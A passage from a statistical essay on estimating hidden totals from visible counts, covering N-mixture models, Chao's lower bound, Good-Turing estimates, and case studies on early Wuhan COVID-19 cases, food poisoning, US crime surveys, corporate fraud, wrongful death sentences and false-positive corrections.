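Raftery's Bayesian method is less sensitive to small changes in the data. The true total behind the five counts was 75, and the method's 80 percent interval runs from 28 to 211. Changing the count of 27 to 28 shifts the interval only slightly, to between 30 and 240. In simulations, 82 percent of these intervals contained the true total, close to the intended 80 percent.

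However, those simulations drew p evenly from the whole range between 0 and 1, so half the searches found more than half of what was there. Raftery also tried seven other difficult samples from Olkin and colleagues. The one with the lowest p, 0.06, had 15 counts of a population of 48, and its interval of 6 to 35 missed the true total. One miss in eight is no worse than expected of an 80 percent interval, but an ant search is more like that sample than like the average simulation.

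More counts of this kind also do little to rule out very large totals. Doubling a large N and halving p leaves the mean unchanged and the variance almost unchanged, so the likelihood levels off as N grows instead of falling towards zero. W. D. Kahn pointed out in 1987 that the prior then determines how quickly the posterior probability of very large totals falls.

### Counts from many places

Ecologists have tried to get around this by counting at many sites. *N-Mixture Models for Estimating Population Size from Spatially Replicated Counts* (Royle, 2004) introduced a model for surveys in which observers visit each site several times and count animals without marking them. The model assumes that the number of animals at a site stays the same between visits, and that the numbers at different sites follow a known kind of distribution, such as the Poisson. The counts then determine both p and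 the distribution's average, λ.

Repeat visits are informative because two counts at one site depend on the same animals, so both tend to be high or both low. Their covariance is p² times the variance of N between sites. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so the covariance is p²λ and the average count is pλ. Dividing the first by the second gives p. (Royle's method uses all the information in the counts, but this is why it can work.)

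Suppose kitchens have 30 ants on average and p = 0.1, so the average count is three. If the totals follow a Poisson distribution, the covariance is 0.3, and dividing it by the average count correctly gives p = 0.1. If the ants clump, so that the variance of the totals is 120 instead of 30, the covariance is 1.2. The same division gives p = 0.4 and an average of only 7.5 ants per kitchen. Royle also offers a version for clumped populations, but the user has to choose between the two versions using the same sparse counts.

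When the assumptions held, Royle's simulations gave reasonable estimates from little data. With 20 sites and an average of two animals at each, the true total averaged 40. With five visits and p = 0.25, the middle half of the estimates ran from 32 to 54, and the 95 percent intervals contained the true total 89 percent of the time.

Barker, Schofield and colleagues (2018), in *On the reliability of N‐mixture models for count data*, concluded that typical surveys are not good enough for this. They advised ecologists with only counts to estimate relative abundance (whether one place has more animals than another), and those who need totals to collect extra data that help to measure p.

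A companion paper, *On the robustness of N‐mixture models* (Link, Schofield and colleagues, 2018), tested three small departures from the assumptions: observers count some animals twice, the population changes a little between visits, or the chance of noticing an animal, p, changes a little between visits. Each could cause a large error in the estimated total while being too small for the usual checks of model fit to detect.

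This can happen with the formula for a single kitchen. With 100 ants and p = 0.2, the counts have a mean of 20 and a variance of 16, and the formula gives 20² / 4 = 100. If p is 0.18 on half the evenings and 0.22 on the others, the mean is still 20 but the variance rises to 19.96, and the estimate is 10,000. If p stays at 0.2 but the householder double-counts one in 20 of the ants in view, the estimate is 183. Counts from many sites reduce such errors, but they rely on the same kind of information.

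*Bayesian Multi-Species N-Mixture Models for Unmarked Animal Communities* (2021) defends these models against an earlier finding that they sometimes estimate a p close to zero and an infinite population. Its simulations covered a wide range of sample sizes, populations and detection probabilities, and showed no evidence of this problem. In its study of real birds, the estimates of p ranged from 0.047 for the tree swallow to 0.564 for Swainson's thrush, and the population estimates stayed finite.

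The simulations answer the worry about infinite estimates well, but not the criticism from Link and colleagues, because they generated data from the models they were testing, so the models' assumptions were true. Even then, when populations were large, p was small and many counts were zero, the calculation failed to settle on an answer for up to 20 percent of the quantities it was estimating. A householder with a low p and no marked ants is still better off measuring p.

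### Two kitchens with the same sightings

Recognising individual ants does not fully solve the problem if some are harder to see than others. Suppose the householder can tell every ant apart and searches each of two kitchens three times. An ant's chance of being noticed, p, stays the same from one search to the next.

| | Kitchen A | Kitchen B |
|---|---|---|
| Ants that are harder to see | 200, with p = 0.1 | 200, with p = 0.2 |
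| Ants that are easier to see | 100, with p = 0.4 | 40, with p = 0.5 |
| **Total** | **300** | **240** |
| Average number seen once | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Average number seen twice | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| Average number seen three times | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Average number never seen | 167.4 | 107.4 |

The kitchens differ only in the ants that nobody saw. The data would still match if each kitchen had ten times as many ants, so a larger population would not help to tell them apart. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that different models predict the same data but imply different totals. The bold and shy ants were a simpler case, since two searches of those 200 ants give the same averages as two searches of about 138 equally visible ones.

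This happens because three searches give only three pieces of information about the ants: N times the average p, N times the average p² and N times the average p³. Many combinations of N and unevenness share all three. A fourth search would add N times the average p⁴, which in principle distinguishes kitchens A and B, but the expected numbers of ants seen once, twice, three times and four times would each differ between them by less than 1.5. Other pairs of kitchens would match in all four searches.

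*Moment-based Bayesian Poisson Mixtures for inferring unobserved units* (Alunni Fegatelli and Tardella, 2018) makes the same point about searches that run continuously. If the case seen most often was seen M times, the data contain information about only the first M of these averages. The paper's method allows for almost any kind of unevenness. In nine of 12 simulated settings, its 95 percent intervals contained the true total at least 98 percent of the time. In a setting where a fifth of the cases were much easier to see than the rest, they contained it only 72 percent of the time.

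The error also has no upper limit. If either kitchen had another 1,000 ants, each with a 0.001 chance of being noticed in a search, three searches would find about three of them. Estimating the total requires an assumption about how many such ants there are, and we cannot test that assumption from the sightings.

### A minimum for the unseen

It is still possible to estimate a minimum. Chao, who tried several methods on Edinburgh's taxis, found one that needs only the number of cases seen exactly once over the whole search (singletons) and the number seen twice.

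Suppose each ant has its own rate, r, which is the number of times the householder should expect to see it during the search. If sightings are independent, the Poisson formula gives the chance of seeing that ant a particular number of times:

- never: e⁻ʳ
- once: r × e⁻ʳ
- twice: r² × e⁻ʳ / 2

Let f₀, f₁ and f₂ be the expected numbers of ants seen never, once and twice, which are the sums of these chances over all the ants. Now take a weighted average of the rates, in which each ant's weight is its chance of escaping notice, e⁻ʳ. The weights add up to f₀, so the average rate is f₁/f₀ and the average squared rate is 2f₂/f₀. An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so

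2f₂ / f₀ ≥ (f₁ / f₀)²

which rearranges to

f₀ ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

With 12 ants seen once and four seen twice, the minimum number of unseen ants is 144 / 8 = 18. If every ant is equally easy to see, 18 is also the estimate. There are probably more if some ants are easier to see than others.

For a fixed number of searches, T, the minimum is multiplied by (T − 1)/T. The minimum is about 82 unseen ants in both kitchen A and kitchen B, which is correct because they have 167 and 107. Non-identifiability is not a problem for the formula because it does not require choosing between the two kitchens.

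Calling this estimate a lower bound is slightly misleading, because the bound holds for expected counts and the householder has only the observed ones. If, by chance, two ants rather than four had been seen twice, the same 12 ants seen once would have implied 36 unseen ants, which could easily be more than there are. A minimum estimated from a small sample therefore needs an interval around it.

### Will the next one be new?

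The same records can answer a different question, which is how likely the next sighting is to be an ant that the householder has not seen before. The Good-Turing estimate, which bears the names of the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

chance that the next sighting is new ≈ singletons / total sightings

Twelve ants seen once and four seen twice make 20 sightings, so the estimated chance that the next sighting is of a new ant is 12/20, or 60 percent. If a randomly chosen sighting had come last, it would have been of a new ant only if that ant did not appear in the other 19, which is true only of the 12 ants seen once. This works however uneven the ants' chances of being seen are, provided that sightings are independent and the search continues in the same way.

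Knowing the chance that the next ant seen will be a new one isn't enough to estimate the total. That chance could be 60 percent because 18 unseen ants are fairly easy to find, or because 10,000 unseen ants hardly ever come out. A householder deciding whether to look for another hour needs to know only the chance.

### Gwern's shower controls

In *How Many Shower Controls Are There?*, the writer Gwern describes running into this problem while travelling in the United States in 2024 and 2025, when every place to stay seemed to have a different shower control. The first repeat came at the 12th place, and after 20 stays Gwern had seen 14 designs.

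Before the first repeat, there was almost nothing to estimate from, because four different controls in a row would be normal whether there were 100 designs or 100 trillion. The first repeat allowed a rough estimate based on the birthday problem, the problem of finding how many people must be in a room before two are likely to share a birthday. If there are N equally common designs, the first repeat comes after about √(πN/2) stays on average. Setting this equal to 12 gives 92 designs.

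The full 20 stays gave a much lower figure, a posterior mean of 34 designs with a 95 percent interval of 18 to 72. Gwern assumed that every design was equally common and used a flat prior that stopped at 100. Adding that the first repeat came at the 12th stay made no real difference, because under this model the count of 14 different designs in 20 stays already contains all the information about the total. The 21st stay had a 53 percent chance of having a new design, and another 10 stays would be expected to turn up about five.

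Some designs are surely more common than others, though, and Chao's minimum would have been a better tool for that. It needs the number of designs seen once and the number seen twice, which Gwern had not recorded. Two possible records show how much this matters:

| What the 20 stays could have been | Minimum number of designs | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|
| Eight designs seen once and six seen twice | 19 | 40% |
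| 13 designs seen once and one seen seven times | 88 | 65% |

The first column of results comes from Gwern, and the second is the Good-Turing estimate. The 88 in the first column comes from a corrected version of the ordinary formula, which would divide by zero because no design was seen exactly twice. Both records have 14 different designs in 20 stays, so that total is not enough to choose between them, but a photograph of each shower would have been enough.

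Gwern concluded that there are almost certainly more than 20 designs. That is a little strong, since the interval starts at 18 and one of the possible minimums is 19. But the true number would be that low only if common and rare designs were both unusually well balanced.

### Singletons that are mistakes

Photographs would not have helped if Gwern had failed to recognise a shower from a different angle. A missed match turns one design seen twice into two singletons, and Chao's minimum is very sensitive to such errors. In the kitchen with 12 singletons and four ants seen twice, one missed match would give 14 singletons and three ants seen twice. The minimum number of unseen ants would then rise from 18 to 14² / 6, or about 33. False positives also inflate the minimum. If six of the 12 singletons were coffee grounds, the correct minimum would be 6² / 8, or 4.5, instead of 18.

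Real cases can also produce too many singletons if the first sighting prevents a second. Tuoto, Di Cecco and Tancredi, in *Bayesian one-inflated models for population size estimation*, estimated how many people were involved in exploiting prostitution in Italy in 2014, using criminal complaints that had led to proceedings. Of the 2,740 people in the records, 2,269 appeared only once. Someone in prison after a first charge is unlikely to face another that year. Tuoto and colleagues had to match people by date of birth, country of birth and gender, and name matching errors as another possible source of extra singletons.

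Chao's method, which is meant to give a minimum, produced an estimate of 9,851 people. Tuoto and colleagues then used a model in which some people who would otherwise have appeared several times appear only once. Their estimate was 3,889 people, with a 95 percent interval of 3,652 to 4,155. This lowered the estimated number of people missing from the records from about 7,100 to about 1,150.

The lower figure isn't necessarily right. Tuoto and colleagues' model assumes that, apart from the extra singletons, everyone has the same rate of being charged. A large group of people whom the police rarely catch would also produce many singletons, and in that case the high estimate would be closer to the truth. They found overwhelming support for their model over one with equal rates and no extra singletons, but that comparison didn't include a model with uneven rates.

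Their results for another population show how much the choice of model can matter. In Rotterdam in 1994, 2,029 opiate users applied for methadone treatment, 1,206 of them only once. The estimated total is 2,929 users if rates are assumed to be equal. Allowing for extra singletons lowers the estimate to 2,500, but allowing for uneven rates as well raises it to 3,753, with an interval of 2,965 to 5,488. Checking the identities of a sample of the singletons would show how many are missed matches, which cannot be determined from the counts alone with any of these models.

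## How far have true totals exceeded visible counts?

Sightings alone may not reveal p, but information from somewhere else sometimes can. In January 2020 it came from airline passenger figures.

### Three travellers from Wuhan

By 16 January 2020, officials in Wuhan, China, had confirmed 41 cases of pneumonia caused by the new coronavirus that causes COVID-19. Doctors had found three more cases in travellers from Wuhan, two in Thailand and one in Japan. The next day, Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues (2020) used those three cases to estimate the city's total in *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City*.

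The 41 cases were no help, because nobody outside Wuhan knew how hard its hospitals were looking. For the travellers, though, the group at Imperial College London could work out p. An infected person would join the count abroad only by flying out after catching the virus and before a hospital at home detected the illness. They assumed that this took ten days on average: five or six for symptoms to appear, and another four or five for a hospital to find the case. About 3,301 international passengers a day left Wuhan's airport, which served an area of 19 million people. This gives

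p = (3,301 / 19,000,000) × 10 ≈ 0.0017

estimated total = 3 / p ≈ 1,727

The published estimate was 1,723 cases, apparently because the formula behind it leaves out the three already found abroad. The multiplier for those three was about 576. The estimate was 42 times the 41 confirmed cases, which means officials in Wuhan had found about 2.4 percent of the cases.

The 95 percent interval ran from 427 to 4,471. That is a tenfold range, as it was for three ants on one tile, and for the same reason. Imai and colleagues also recalculated the total with different inputs:

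| Inputs | Estimated total | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 1,723 | 427 to 4,471 |
| Airport serves 11 million people | 996 | 246 to 2,586 |
| Detection takes eight days | 2,155 | 535 to 5,590 |
| Two cases abroad | 1,149 | 190 to 3,549 |
| Four cases abroad | 2,298 | 712 to 5,341 |

Adding or removing one traveller changes the estimate by about 575 cases. Even so, the lowest number in the table, 190, is more than four times the 44 cases then known in Wuhan and abroad. The estimate was far too rough for working out how many hospital beds Wuhan needed, but it was good evidence that the official count was much too low.

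The table leaves out some assumptions. The calculation assumes that doctors abroad would find every infected traveller. If they found only half, p halves and the total rises to about 3,450. Some travellers would also have gone home before falling ill, which again makes the true total higher. But if the virus had spread mostly among wealthier people, who fly more, or if some people flew abroad for treatment, p was higher and the total lower. The estimate covers only people ill enough to need a hospital, so mild cases would add to the total.

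Officials may have missed so many cases because hospitals looked for the disease mainly among people with a link to one seafood market. Most of the confirmed cases had such a link, but at least two of the three travellers had never been to the market.

On 22 January the Imperial group published a second report under the same title, *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City* (2020). Cases abroad had reached seven, and the estimate rose to 4,000, with a range of 1,000 to 9,700. Dividing 7 by the original p of 0.001737 gives nearly the same answer, about 4,030. The group warned readers not to conclude that the outbreak had doubled in six days, because the counts abroad were still very small and were reported late.

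Later reconstructions gave much larger numbers. A model in The Lancet estimated that up to 75,800 people in Wuhan might have caught the virus by 25 January, according to Medical Xpress' *Modelling study estimates spread of 2019 novel coronavirus* (2020). Another early model estimated about 21,000 infections (interval 11,000 to 33,000) between 1 and 22 January, and that officials were finding 5 percent of cases. These totals include mild infections and people who had not yet fallen ill, and they cover later dates in a growing epidemic, so they can't show whether Imai and colleagues' estimate of 1,723 was right. Like that estimate, though, they indicate that the confirmed cases were a small fraction of the total.

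### Food poisoning

Most people with food poisoning stay at home until it passes. A case enters the national figures only if the person sees a doctor and gives a sample, and a laboratory then looks for the right germ, finds it and reports it. As with the ants, p is the product of the chances of passing each stage. Researchers can estimate each chance separately, for example by asking the public how often they see a doctor about diarrhoea.

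The newest US figures on foodborne illness come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025) combined surveillance records with other sources to estimate illness from seven major germs in 2019. Six of them caused 9.9 million illnesses, according to CDC's *Estimates*. Together, the seven put 53,300 people in hospital and killed 931.

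There is no national count of food poisoning cases to compare with the estimated 9.9 million. Hospitalizations are the closest thing to visible cases, although their number is also an estimate. There were about 186 illnesses for each hospitalization and more than 10,000 for each death.

An earlier estimate shows how uncertain such totals are. *Foodborne illness acquired in the United States* (2011) put the yearly total for 31 germs at 9.4 million, with a 90 percent interval of 6.6 to 12.7 million. The newer total is higher even though it covers far fewer germs. Four germs included in both estimates made up 88 percent of the older total, or about 8.3 million illnesses, so the like-for-like increase is roughly a fifth. Because the older interval is so wide, this increase is weak evidence that food poisoning became more common.

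The main objection concerns norovirus, a stomach bug that accounted for 58 percent of the illnesses in the 2011 estimate. People catch it from each other as well as from food, and a patient usually can't tell which. Nobody observes the share that came from food directly, so the researchers had to assume it. If the true share were half of what they assumed, norovirus's part of the 2011 total would fall from about 5.5 million illnesses to 2.7 million, even though the same number of people were ill.

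### Crimes that never reach the police

The US government measures crime in two ways. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) adds up the offences that police forces record. Interviewers for the National Crime Victimization Survey ask people aged 12 or over in a random sample of households what crimes they have experienced and whether anyone told the police. The answers directly give p for the reporting stage.

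*Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimated that Americans suffered 6.7 million violent crimes and 13.1 million property crimes in 2024. The police learned of 48 percent of the violent crimes and 30 percent of the property crimes, so the estimated totals were 2.1 and 3.3 times the numbers known to police.

The survey also misses crimes. In 2024, a randomly chosen half of the sample answered the old questionnaire and the other half answered a redesigned one, so a large difference between the two totals must come mainly from the questionnaires. The table compares Tapp and Coen's figures with those for the new questionnaire from Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*.

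| Crime | Reported to police | Total, old questionnaire | Total, new questionnaire | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 75% | 0.84 million | 1.19 million | +42% |
| Robbery | 73% | 0.64 million | 0.63 million | −2% |
| Aggravated assault | 69% | 1.34 million | 1.30 million | −3% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 41% | 1.61 million | 1.87 million | +16% |
| Simple assault | 40% | 4.13 million | 5.37 million | +30% |
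| Other theft | 25% | 10.62 million | 13.93 million | +31% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 24% | 0.56 million | 0.91 million | +62% |

Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, notes that the gap between the questionnaires was generally larger for crimes that victims tend not to report. That makes sense, because someone who did not tell the police may not tell an interviewer either unless asked a good question. Motor vehicle theft is an exception. Few people forget that their car was stolen, so a change in wording may explain that gap better than improved recall does.

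With the new questionnaire, the total for violent crime in 2024 is 8.2 million. Results from the old questionnaire imply that the police heard about roughly 3.2 million violent crimes. If they heard about none of the additional crimes found with the new questionnaire, the share reported falls from 48 to 39 percent, and the ratio of total to reported crimes rises from 2.1 to 2.6.

The multiplier also differs if you start from police records. Police recorded 370.8 violent offences per 100,000 people in 2024, excluding simple assault, according to Watford's *New federal data reinforces nationwide drop in crime since pandemic peak*. With the same exclusion, the old questionnaire gives 2.54 million violent crimes, or about 748 per 100,000 people, twice the police figure. Yet victims said the police learned of 60 percent of those crimes, which would make the multiplier only 1.7. Chance may explain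 some of the difference, and some may be crimes that officers heard about but never recorded, or recorded as something less serious.

For 2025, Truman and Tapp's preliminary totals are 7.5 million violent crimes and 14.9 million property crimes. Their standard errors imply 95 percent intervals of about 6.6 to 8.4 million and 14.3 to 15.5 million. Recorded violent crime also fell that year by 9.3 percent, and recorded property crime by 12.4 percent, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). The latest available figures for the share of crimes reported to the police are from 2024.

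Those shares are unreliable for individual crimes. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of rapes and sexual assaults reported to the police fell from 46 to 24 percent, while the share of robberies reported rose from 42 to 73 percent. Both changes were statistically significant, but victims are unlikely to have changed their behaviour so much in a year. The multiplier for rape and sexual assault would have risen from 2.2 to 4.2.

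The most serious objection to the survey is its low response rate. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, notes that only 49 percent of the people selected in 2024 took part, the lowest share up to then, down from nearly 90 percent in 1993. In 2025, 53 percent of households took part, and 78 percent of the eligible people in those households responded, for an overall rate of about 41 percent.

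Statisticians weight the answers so that the sample matches the population, but weighting can't correct for differences they don't know about. If the 51 percent who did not take part in 2024 suffered twice as much crime as similar people who did, the true total would be about 1.5 times the estimate. As Lohr points out, the published confidence intervals do not cover this kind of error.

### Frauds at Arthur Andersen's clients

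Dyck, Morse and Zingales used a rare event that suddenly made some companies' frauds easier to find, since surveying fraudulent executives would reveal little.

Arthur Andersen was one of the five big US accounting firms and audited about a fifth of the country's large public companies. One of them was Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001 and led to Andersen's collapse. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for existing problems because they could be blamed for any they missed. Journalists were also looking, as were investors betting that share prices would fall.

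Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 of these former clients with 2,404 other large companies. They looked only at misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so nobody could have behaved better in anticipation of the extra scrutiny. If the two groups were equally dishonest beforehand, and if nearly everything at Andersen's former clients came out, then

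normal chance of detection ≈ exposure rate at other companies / exposure rate at former Andersen clients

One of their measures is restatements (corrections to accounts a company has already published), excluding those for clerical errors. Their results imply that 51 of the 353 former clients (14.4 percent) had a restatement, compared with 117 of the other 2,404 (4.9 percent). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a detection probability of 0.34. For frauds that auditors exposed, the result was 0.29. Combining the two measures gave a best estimate of 0.33, with a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 0.45, so the total is about three times the visible count, with a range of 2.2 to 4.1 times.

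In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing securities fraud (misleading investors) that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that come to light, gives an estimated total of 10 percent, with an interval of 7 to 14 percent.

If some frauds at Andersen's former clients stayed hidden, the normal chance of detection is lower than 0.33 and there is more fraud than estimated, which is why Dyck and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound. But the estimate is too high if Andersen's clients were more dishonest to begin with, because part of the difference between them and other companies would then reflect extra fraud instead of extra scrutiny.

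They tested the second possibility in several ways. Between 1998 and 2000, Andersen's clients did no worse than other companies on any of eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded. The ratio was close to 1 for both restatements and enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, as expected if the groups were alike.

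For securities fraud lawsuits the ratio was 0.63. With only 53 cases, that is statistically compatible with 1, but it is still a concern because the 10 percent figure is an estimate of securities fraud. The ratio for these lawsuits during the period of extra scrutiny was 0.47, which would put the share of fraudulent companies at 7 percent. Dyck and colleagues get 10 percent by applying the detection probability from restatements and auditor-exposed frauds to securities fraud in general. This is sensible because a new auditor is likely to notice false accounts but may be unable to notice, say, price fixing, so 0.47 is probably too high. But the 10 percent figure still assumes that one kind of misconduct is about as hard to detect as another.

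The numbers are also small. Auditors exposed only 21 of the frauds in the study, and the published ratio implies that seven were at Andersen's former clients and 14 at other companies. With five instead of seven, the detection probability would have been 0.41 instead of 0.29. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), estimated that only a quarter of frauds came to light and that one large company in seven was committing one. The visible frauds may also include false positives, because they are allegations that companies settled out of court, and no judge or jury decided whether anyone had meant to deceive.

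The evidence that much fraud stays hidden is fairly strong, since all four of the study's measures support it, but there is much weaker evidence for the specific figure of one company in ten rather than one in 14 or one in seven.

### Innocent people sentenced to death

Antonin Scalia, a justice of the US Supreme Court, once put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027 percent. He divided the number of known exonerations, almost all of them for murder or rape, by the number of convictions for all serious crimes. This naive reading assumes that every wrongful conviction is discovered (p = 1). The assumption is particularly bad here because about 95 percent of these convictions follow a guilty plea, and hardly anyone re-examines them.

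Death sentences make up less than a tenth of 1 percent of US prison sentences but accounted for about 12 percent of known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012. Prisoners on death row nearly always have lawyers, and courts review their cases repeatedly. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, reasoned that a search this thorough might eventually find most of the innocent people sentenced to death.

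Between 1973 and 2004, US courts sentenced 7,482 people to death. Of these, 117, or 1.6 percent, had been exonerated through proceedings that began before the end of 2004. That percentage underestimates the share who were innocent, because many prisoners had not been on death row for long and many others had left it. More than a third had their sentences reduced, usually to life in prison. Most of the effort to prove their innocence stopped once they no longer faced execution, and their exoneration rate was about an eighth of the rate on death row.

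Gross and colleagues therefore used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when some patients leave a trial early. For each period after conviction, they calculated the chance of exoneration among only the prisoners still under threat of execution, then combined the periods. Suppose 1,000 people are on death row for ten years and courts exonerate 10 of them. Another 490 then have their sentences reduced, and courts exonerate five of the remaining 500 over the next ten years. Dividing all exonerations by all prisoners gives 15 in 1,000, or 1.5 percent. But a prisoner who stayed on death row for both decades had a 1 percent chance of exoneration in each, which combines to 1 − 0.99², or about 2 percent.

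With the real data, someone who remained under threat of execution for 21.4 years had a 4.1 percent chance of exoneration, with a 95 percent interval of 2.8 to 5.2 percent. Applying that rate to all 7,482 people gives about 307 innocent prisoners, or 2.6 for each one exonerated.

This calculation assumes that the prisoners who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed. Gross and colleagues instead expect innocence to have been less common among the executed and more common among those whose sentences were reduced, since a judge who suspects a mistake may prefer a life sentence to an execution. When they assumed that no executed prisoner would have been exonerated, and that prisoners with reduced sentences would have had twice the average chance of exoneration, the estimate rose to 4.4 percent. They therefore call 4.1 percent conservative.

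Calling the estimate "conservative" depends on that doubling, which no data measure. If prisoners with reduced sentences had only the average chance, the same method would give about 3.3 percent. Their chance would have to be 1.77 times the average for the method to give 4.1 percent.

The other main objection is that exoneration does not prove innocence. If one in ten of the exonerated prisoners was guilty, the estimate falls to 3.7 percent, and if one in five was guilty, it falls to 3.3 percent. But the estimate surely also misses some innocent people who spent more than 21 years on death row without being exonerated. Even the lower figures are more than 100 times Scalia's. These estimates apply only to death sentences, and Gross and colleagues say that nobody can extend them to other crimes.

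### Why the multipliers differ

| Total | Visible count | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Serious coronavirus cases in Wuhan, January 2020 | Confirmed cases | 42 (10 to 109) |
| Foodborne illnesses, 2019 | People in hospital | About 186 |
| Property crimes, 2024 | Crimes reported to police | 3.3 |
| Violent crimes, 2024 | Crimes reported to police | 2.1 |
| Corporate frauds, around 2001 | Frauds that came to light | 3 (2.2 to 4.1) |
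| Innocent people sentenced to death, 1973 to 2004 | Exonerations | 2.6 (1.8 to 3.3) |

The ranges in brackets allow for chance but not for mistaken assumptions. Applying the folk rule of a hundred to crime, fraud or death sentences would overestimate the total at least thirtyfold.

Severity explains some of the differences. A mild stomach upset rarely leads to a laboratory test, and the police hear about 69 percent of aggravated assaults but only 40 percent of simple ones. Reporting of side effects from drugs and vaccines also depends on how bad the reaction was. But severity can't explain all of the differences, because rape is among the most serious crimes in the survey and has the lowest share reported. The Wuhan estimate included only people ill enough for a hospital, and its multiplier was still 42.

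Incentives also affect whether people report crimes. Someone whose car is stolen usually needs a police report to claim on the insurance and has some hope of getting the car back, while someone whose bicycle is stolen may expect only paperwork. Victims also keep quiet because they fear reprisals or don't want to get the offender into trouble, especially when they know the offender. People with the best information about a fraud often have the most to lose by sharing it.

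The effect of search effort is clearest when two groups differ in little else. Companies that lost Andersen as their auditor were about three times as likely as others to have to correct their accounts, and prisoners who left death row were about an eighth as likely to be exonerated as those who stayed. Most wrongly convicted people in US prisons have probably had far less scrutiny than either group, so a multiplier of 2.6 would be much too low for them.

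None of this shows how large the gap usually is, because researchers choose what to study. Estimating hidden cases takes years, and few people would start if they expected the visible count to be nearly complete. Suppose the total is 1.2 times the count in 80 of 100 fields and ten times the count in the other 20. If researchers study half of the fields with large gaps but only one in 20 of the rest, the ratios they publish will average about 7.5, compared with about 3 across all 100 fields.

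The crime survey has less of this problem because its interviewers ask about a fixed list of crimes, whether or not victims tend to report them. Its multipliers range from 1.3 for motor vehicle theft to 4.2 for rape and sexual assault.

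## When does a visible count overstate the problem?

The multipliers for crime, fraud and food poisoning mostly assume that whatever somebody counted was real. But a householder who bends down to look at three ants may find that two of them are coffee grounds. Adding such mistakes to the basic relation gives

expected count = N × p + M × f

Here M is the number of non-cases (things someone could mistake for a case), and f is the false-positive rate, the chance that a given non-case gets counted.

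Suppose the counter has 10 ants and 400 coffee grounds. The householder notices 20 percent of the ants and takes 1 percent of the grounds for ants. On average the count is 2 + 4 = 6, which is less than the true total of 10. Dividing it by p gives 30, which is three times the true total. The count is too low and the estimate is too high, because dividing by p multiplies the mistakes along with the ants:

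average estimate = N + M × f / p

The count itself is too high only when false positives outnumber missed cases. Here there are four false positives and eight missed ants, so the count is four too low.

### Looking for something rare

False positives do most damage when true cases are rare. Suppose doctors check 100,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. The test catches half of the true cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The expected count is

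100 × 0.5 + 99,900 × 0.01 = 50 + 999 = 1,049

Dividing by p gives 2,098, or 21 times the true total. Only about 5 percent of the people flagged have the disease. The count would stay at or below the true total only if the test flagged no more than about one healthy person in 2,000.

If 10,000 of the 100,000 people had the disease, the same test would flag 5,900. Dividing by p would give 11,800, which is only 18 percent too high. Even a highly accurate test can produce mostly false positives if the condition is rare enough. David Hemenway, a public health researcher at Harvard, discusses this effect in *False positive paradox in survey research* (2026).

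Someone who knows both error rates can remove the false positives. Rogan and Gladen gave the correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). If r is the share of people the test flags, then

true share = (r − f) / (p − f)

The numerator is r minus the share of people the test would flag if nobody were ill. The denominator is how much the disease raises a person's chance of being flagged. In the example, r is 0.01049, so the true share is 0.00049 / 0.49 = 0.001, or 100 people in 100,000.

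The formula works perfectly there because f is exactly 1 percent. The table shows what happens if the doctors have f slightly wrong.

| False-positive rate the doctors assume | Estimate when 100 people are ill | Estimate when 10,000 people are ill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 303 | 10,183 |
| 1.0% (correct) | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1.1% | −104 | 9,816 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate hardly matters for the common disease, but for the rare one it triples the estimate or makes it negative. An error in p matters far less. If the doctors thought the test caught 40 percent of true cases instead of 50, they would estimate that 126 people had the rare disease.

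According to the Bristol Vaccine Centre's software notes, the correction needs exact error rates, which are very hard to obtain. To measure f, the doctors could try the test on 10,000 people known to be healthy. They would expect about 100 false positives, give or take 10. That margin would leave the estimate for the rare disease uncertain by about 200 people in either direction, twice the number who are ill. Even if the doctors knew f exactly, chance variation in the count would leave an uncertainty of about 65 people.

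A better remedy is to check the flagged cases again. If the doctors repeat the test on the 1,049 people and its errors are independent each time, it will flag about 25 of the 50 true cases and 10 of the 999 others. A true case has a 0.25 chance of being flagged twice, so the estimate is 35 / 0.25 = 140, much closer to the true total of 100. But the errors may not be independent, since a coffee ground shaped like an ant will still look like one on the second check.

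### People who say they were there

In surveys about rare events, nearly all respondents are non-cases. A survey of 10,000 American adults found that 7 percent said they had been present at a mass shooting and 2 percent that they had been injured in one. *It's JAMA time, baby! Junk science presented as public health research* (2025) criticises the researchers for treating these answers as facts about shootings. It quotes a reader's rough calculation that 500 shootings a year for 50 years, with 100 people at each, would make 2.5 million people, or less than 1 percent of adults.

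The 7 percent figure is possible, because the survey counted anyone close enough to hear the gunfire. With 25,000 shootings and about 260 million adults, it would require around 700 people within earshot of each shooting. The 2 percent figure is much harder to believe, because it would require about 200 injured survivors per shooting.

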